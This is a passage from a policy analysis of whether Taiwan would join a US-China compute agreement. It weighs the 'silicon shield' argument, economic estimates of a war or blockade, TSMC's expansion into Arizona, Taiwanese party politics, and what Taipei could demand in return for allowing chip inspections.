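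Beijing would have doubts about accepting Taiwan's participation in exchange for a halt to US arms sales. The Taiwan Relations Act provides that the United States will make available the arms Taiwan needs to defend itself, and a later president could resume sales that Trump had stopped. Taiwan's rights under a treaty would be harder to revoke. Beijing would therefore have reason to ask for concessions that Washington could not easily reverse, or to make Taiwan's participation depend on Washington continuing to withhold arms. The second option would put chip inspections at risk whenever the United States and China disagreed about arms.

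## Taiwan's own stake in its "silicon shield"

Apart from the risk of losing American support, Taipei might hesitate to join a compute agreement because many people in Taiwan believe in a *silicon shield*, the idea that the world's dependence on chips made on the island helps deter a Chinese attack. An agreement that limited those chips could weaken this protection, if it exists.

### Three versions of the argument

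The phrase "silicon shield" goes back to a newspaper article by the journalist Craig Addison, *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* (2000). Addison pointed out that American companies such as IBM, Dell and Cisco relied on Taiwanese factories. He thought it highly probable that the United States would fight if Taiwan were attacked, because an attack would wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, which he thought had more to do with Kuwait's oil than with defending Kuwait.

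Addison changed the argument in a 2009 documentary, saying that Beijing would not attack Taiwan because doing so would wreck China's own industry. By then, he explains on the industry site SemiWiki, much of Taiwan's electronics production had moved to mainland China, though Taiwanese companies still controlled it.

The third version is that a war would harm everyone so much that every government has a reason to prevent it. The Taipei Times reported that Taiwan's economics minister made this argument in 2022, saying the whole world would suffer if something happened to Taiwan.

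The three versions can change independently. A new fab in Arizona reduces the United States' dependence on Taiwan but not China's. An American export ban reduces what China would lose in a war but not what Europe would lose.

### How the versions hold up

China has depended heavily on Taiwanese chips, though estimates vary. Stimson Center's *Semiconductors and Taiwan's "Silicon Shield"* estimated that Chinese chipmakers produced about 6 per cent of the chips the country's electronics industry needed, and that TSMC supplied 70 per cent of the shortfall. Asia Times puts Taiwan's share of China's chips much lower, at about a third.

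Export controls have since cut China off from most of the best AI chips. *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* (McKinney, 2024) concludes that the more chips China has already lost in peacetime, the less it has to lose by going to war, which is uncomfortable for Washington. This applies mainly to AI chips. Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo still buy processors that TSMC makes for Qualcomm and MediaTek, so a war would still hurt China.

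The argument that Washington would fight for chips has become more popular as AI has grown. The Wall Street Journal's *Taiwan Is the Key to AI Dominance* (2026) argued before Trump's visit to Beijing that the United States could not let its chief rival control the industrial base of the AI race. But the comparison with Kuwait is weak, because China has nuclear weapons and Iraq did not. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, holds that a war between great powers would harm the United States far more than losing the chips would.

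History does not settle whether Taiwan's chip industry protects it. President Truman sent the US Navy into the Taiwan Strait in 1950, decades before Taiwan had a chip industry. A commentator in the Taipei Times (2025) argues that the United States would defend Taiwan for its location even if TSMC did not exist, and that the "silicon shield" slogan harms Taiwan by suggesting that its friends care more about chips than about 23 million people.

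Beijing also wanted Taiwan before the island had a chip industry. Sherry Hsiao of the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Xi has tied his personal legacy to unification and would want Taiwan whatever its economic value. McKinney replies that Beijing has always wanted the island but for 75 years has judged that the harm from an invasion would outweigh the gain, and that chips are now part of that calculation. His reply is sound, but it implies that the shield is one deterrent among several, and nobody can say how much it has contributed to keeping the peace.

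### Chips as a target

Chips could also make an attack more likely. In Addison's 2009 documentary, the Taiwanese chip executive Chih-Yuan Lu compared the industry to a piece of jade in the pocket of someone who cannot defend himself. In June 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist who had worked for the State Council, called for China to seize TSMC, according to McKinney.

China would have trouble using captured fabs because they need foreign parts, materials and engineers. Hsiao adds that Xi probably doesn't want TSMC's factories, because Chinese regulators are considering a rule to keep Chinese companies from depending on them.

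However, Beijing could gain from an attack even if it never ran the fabs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, argue that if Chinese leaders thought the United States was about to gain a decisive lead in AI, they might attack to cut off its chip supply. They add that politics would still matter most in any decision about Taiwan, and that Beijing may not believe the more dramatic forecasts about AI. The United States would also keep the millions of AI chips it already has, so an attack would slow American companies without stopping them.

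The best-known proposal for making the fabs less tempting is to threaten to destroy them. In *Broken Nest*, McKinney and Harris (2021) doubted that the United States could still promise to defeat an invasion, and wanted Taiwan to make conquest unprofitable instead. Taiwan would announce that no invader would get TSMC's fabs intact, perhaps with an automatic mechanism to destroy them once an invasion was confirmed. They cite Sweden, which made a similar threat about its iron mines to deter Nazi Germany. The United States would plan to evacuate the engineers and reassure Beijing that it had no plans to support Taiwan's independence.

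The proposal was unpopular in Taiwan, where senior officials denounced what Chinese propaganda presented as an American plot to blow up TSMC. The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?* objects that Taiwan would need advanced chips for its own missiles during a war. McKinney and Harris recognise that credibility is also a problem, because a government under attack might not want to destroy its own economy.

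A remote shut-off would be easier to carry out. McKinney welcomed the 2024 report that ASML could disable its machines in Taiwan from abroad, partly because a decision in the Netherlands might be more credible than one in Taipei. But he warned that China could first cut the 15 undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet.

Neither threat deals with the danger that Powers-Riggs and Bresnick describe. Destroying the fabs would punish an invader who wanted to use them but help one who wanted to deprive American companies of chips.

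### What a war would cost

The most detailed recent estimate comes from a February 2026 Bloomberg Economics study, reprinted by Insurance Journal (2026). It models a US-China war over Taiwan and, separately, a Chinese blockade without a war. The table gives the change in economic output in the first year.

| | War | Blockade |
|---|---|---|
| World | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| China | −11% | −8.9% |
| United States | −6.6% | −3.2% |
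| Taiwan | −40% | −12.5% |

The war would cost the world about $10.6 trillion. On the same base, the blockade would cost

$10.6 trillion × (5.3 ÷ 9.6) ≈ $5.9 trillion.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. Both crises last a year, although Bloomberg's economists think a war of a few months is plausible and expect a blockade to end much sooner. In the war scenario, trade between the United States and China stops completely, but neither side attacks the other's homeland or uses nuclear weapons. Taiwan's 40 per cent loss is an assumption based on other modern wars.

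The model also assumes that factories cut output in line with the chips they lose. Losing Taiwan removes 62 per cent of the world's cutting-edge logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones. The 62 per cent figure is well below the 90 per cent usually quoted for the most advanced chips, probably because it covers a wider range of processes. Stockpiles would reduce the damage. If every industry that needs chips stopped altogether, the war would cost more than 15 per cent of world output.

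Other methods give smaller totals. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated that a year-long blockade would cost industries such as cars, phones and computers about $1.6 trillion in revenue, according to the Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?*. That figure leaves out the wider effects on trade and finance.

Even the lower estimate supports the third version of the shield. The Bloomberg figures also suggest China would lose a larger share of its output than the United States would in either crisis. That should deter a government that puts growth first, but Defense Priorities thinks Beijing might accept enormous losses if it believed it would otherwise lose its chance at unification.

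### Production abroad and the rule on new processes

TSMC's planned $265 billion investment in Arizona worries those who think American dependence on Taiwan's chips protects the island. Washington wants production to move faster. According to the Stimson Center, the Trump administration aims to meet 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips from domestic factories by the end of Trump's term. Taipei has called moving 40 per cent of its capacity "impossible". In 2025 Taiwan's chief negotiator, Cheng Li-chiun, had also rejected an American suggestion that the two sides split production equally.

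Tariffs are Washington's main means of pressure. In September 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that tariffs were coming for companies that do not make chips in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). Tien Wu, a senior executive at the Taiwanese chip-packaging company ASE, said that expanding abroad was politically right but added, "I don't think we have a choice".

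Taiwan restricts the chipmaking technology that companies can take abroad. In 2025 the legislature gave the government wider powers to refuse overseas investments on national security grounds. Officials used to describe the rule for chips as "N-1", meaning that a fab abroad must be at least one generation behind the newest at home. In late 2025 a deputy minister said the gap should be two generations, or "N-2". How much this restricts TSMC depends on what counts as a generation. Its 3-nanometre fab in Arizona, due to reach volume production in 2027, would be two generations behind only if Taiwan had moved beyond 2 nanometres by then.

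Packaging also keeps the United States dependent on Taiwan for now. David Feith, a former US National Security Council official, told a forum in Taipei in June 2026 that wafers made in Arizona for Nvidia's Blackwell chips still had to go to Taiwan for packaging (Fan 2026, *Taiwan’s global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*). Powers-Riggs and Bresnick doubt that the United States will become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. They add that the period until then could be dangerous, because an attack would do the most harm to American AI before the new plants were ready.

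China is reducing its dependence more slowly. Its chipmakers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick found that Chinese AI chips were less powerful and hard to make in large numbers. McKinney thinks Chinese engineers will eventually find a good enough solution, as they did with older lithography machines. If he is right, Beijing will have less to lose in a war, but also less reason to fear that chips from Taiwan will give the United States a permanent lead.

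### The government's case and the opposition's

Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, made the government's case in the American journal *Foreign Affairs* on 3 November 2026, arguing that the United States cannot win the AI race against China without Taiwan's chips and servers. He wrote that even a large expansion of American manufacturing would meet only a small part of American demand for AI hardware. 聯合新聞網's *投書國際期刊！林佳龍直指美國「AI雄心」有賴台灣* summarises his article at length.

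Lin was partly answering Trump, who says Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry. The US trade deficit with Taiwan had passed $147.6 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán es "indispensable" para las ambiciones de EE.UU. en IA* (2026). Lin replied that Taiwan's success had never come at America's expense. Voice of America reported that the State Department responded warmly but gave particular attention to TSMC's latest $100 billion investment in Arizona, which reduces the dependence Lin was describing.

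Lin's argument would be hard to reconcile with a compute agreement, because if Taiwan is valuable for helping the United States win a race, slowing the race makes it less valuable. But Lin also wrote that safe AI depends on secure and reliable hardware, and offered to work with Washington on testing standards and trustworthy manufacturing. Taipei could build on that offer to present chip inspections as another service that only Taiwan can provide, though Lin addressed it to the United States and its allies, not to Beijing.

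The opposition Kuomintang attacks the government for giving away too much of the chip industry. In March 2025, after TSMC announced a $100 billion investment in Arizona, the former president Ma Ying-jeou accused the government of handing the company to Trump as a "protection fee". A commentary in the Taipei Times defended TSMC's foreign plants as sound business and argued that Taiwan shields TSMC rather than the reverse.

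The Kuomintang puts more faith in dialogue with Beijing and has resisted larger defence budgets. It might therefore welcome a compute agreement that included China but would probably oppose one that gave American officials more control over TSMC. Lai's party would worry more about what Chinese inspectors might learn. Since the opposition controls the legislature, a law on inspections would have to satisfy both sides.

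### How an agreement could weaken the shield

A cap on AI chips would reduce American dependence on Taiwan, because American companies could use fewer of its chips. The loss to TSMC might be smaller than it first appears. Suppose, for illustration, that AI chips bring in a quarter of its revenue and a cap halves their number. At unchanged prices, TSMC would lose

¼ × ½ = 12.5 per cent

of its revenue. But scarce chips would probably sell for more, and TSMC could use some of the idle lines to make phone processors.

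Limits on research could do more lasting damage than a cap, which can be raised later, because a lost lead is hard to recover. If the agreement stopped TSMC from developing better processes but let its competitors catch up with existing ones, Samsung, Intel and eventually China's SMIC would close the gap. The N-2 rule would also lose its purpose, since it keeps Taiwan ahead only while TSMC has newer processes to keep at home.

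Inspectors could speed up that loss. Under the 2025 draft, Beijing would see their findings, which might include how many of the chips on each wafer work and how TSMC achieves that rate. A registry needs only counts, so Taipei could insist that inspectors record nothing about how TSMC processes the wafers.

A cap on AI chips would have the least effect on the cost of war to the wider world. Most of the damage in Bloomberg's model comes from industries such as phones, cars and machinery, and the cap would not affect their chip supply.

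### How an agreement could strengthen it

An agreement might also remove one motive for attack. If Beijing could verify that American companies were keeping to a limit, it would have less reason to fear a sudden American lead and less to gain by cutting off their chips. This is probably the best security argument for Taiwan to join. That argument holds only if Beijing trusts the records, so Taipei also has an interest in strict inspections.

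China and the United States would also each have a reason to keep the fabs intact, because a blockade or an attack would interrupt the records and leave each knowing less about the other's new chips. That reason would be weaker if the parties banned new AI chips altogether, since a destroyed fab could not make any.

The agreement could protect the fabs directly. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they still exchange lists of them every January. A similar article for chips might read:

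> **Protection of listed facilities (illustration).** No Party shall attack, blockade or disable a chip facility on the Inspectorate's list, or help anyone else do so. Listing a facility does not affect any claim to territory.

Beijing refuses to rule out force against Taiwan and would see the word "blockade" in the article as limiting that option, though it might accept a narrower ban on damaging the fabs. If Taiwan were a party, it would have to give up any "broken nest" plan to destroy the fabs itself. The article would also need an exception for inspectors who had to stop forbidden production. The promise would not stop a government that had already decided on war, but breaking it would make a dispute over Taiwan a breach of an agreement with many other members.

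Taiwan could also gain from the inspection work. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published a proposal for an "AI shield", under which Taiwan would make itself indispensable to AI infrastructure and governance as well as to chip production. A permanent inspection office in Taiwan would fit that idea, because other governments would deal with Taipei every week on a matter of their own security, which few of them do now. A voting seat would add to this, but the regular contact might matter nearly as much.

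### What Taiwan could ask for

Taiwan's bargaining power comes from its control of access to the fabs. It can more credibly threaten to refuse inspectors than to stop exports, because stopping exports would ruin its own economy.

This power is limited because Taiwan depends on Dutch lithography machines and American weapons. A commentary in the Taipei Times described President Lai's speech of 20 May 2026 as partly "damage control" after Trump linked a major arms package to relations with Beijing. If Taiwan refused inspections, the United States could raise tariffs or delay weapons, and the Netherlands could withhold the machines. As production grows in Arizona, Taiwan's refusal would also block a smaller share of the world's chips.

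Taipei would therefore do best to bargain early and give access in stages. It could first offer a list of its lithography machines in return for a guarantee that TSMC could keep buying and repairing them. It could admit inspectors to the fabs once the other parties had accepted strict rules on trade secrets. It should accept a production cap or limits on research only if it gets a vote on how they apply, and perhaps a right to renegotiate them if competitors catch up. Staging would protect Taiwan from a repeat of its 2026 trade deal, in which Washington lost the legal basis for its main concession soon after signing.

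Taipei could make some requests of Washington alone. It could ask for a written promise that the United States would not give up arms sales to Taiwan in exchange for Beijing's signature. It could also ask for an end to tariff threats over where TSMC builds its fabs, since inspectors could count chips just as well in Taiwan as in Arizona. The first request would matter more to Taiwan's security, but a president who regards arms sales as leverage might find the second easier to grant.

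How much Taipei asked for would depend on the agreement. A registry would do TSMC little harm if its secrets were safe, and Taiwan would have good reason to join even without a vote. The 2025 draft would give Beijing a veto over much of TSMC's business, which any government in Taipei would find hard to defend to its voters. Taiwan would be in the weakest position if Washington and Beijing settled the terms before presenting them to Taipei, because any change it wanted would reopen their bargain.
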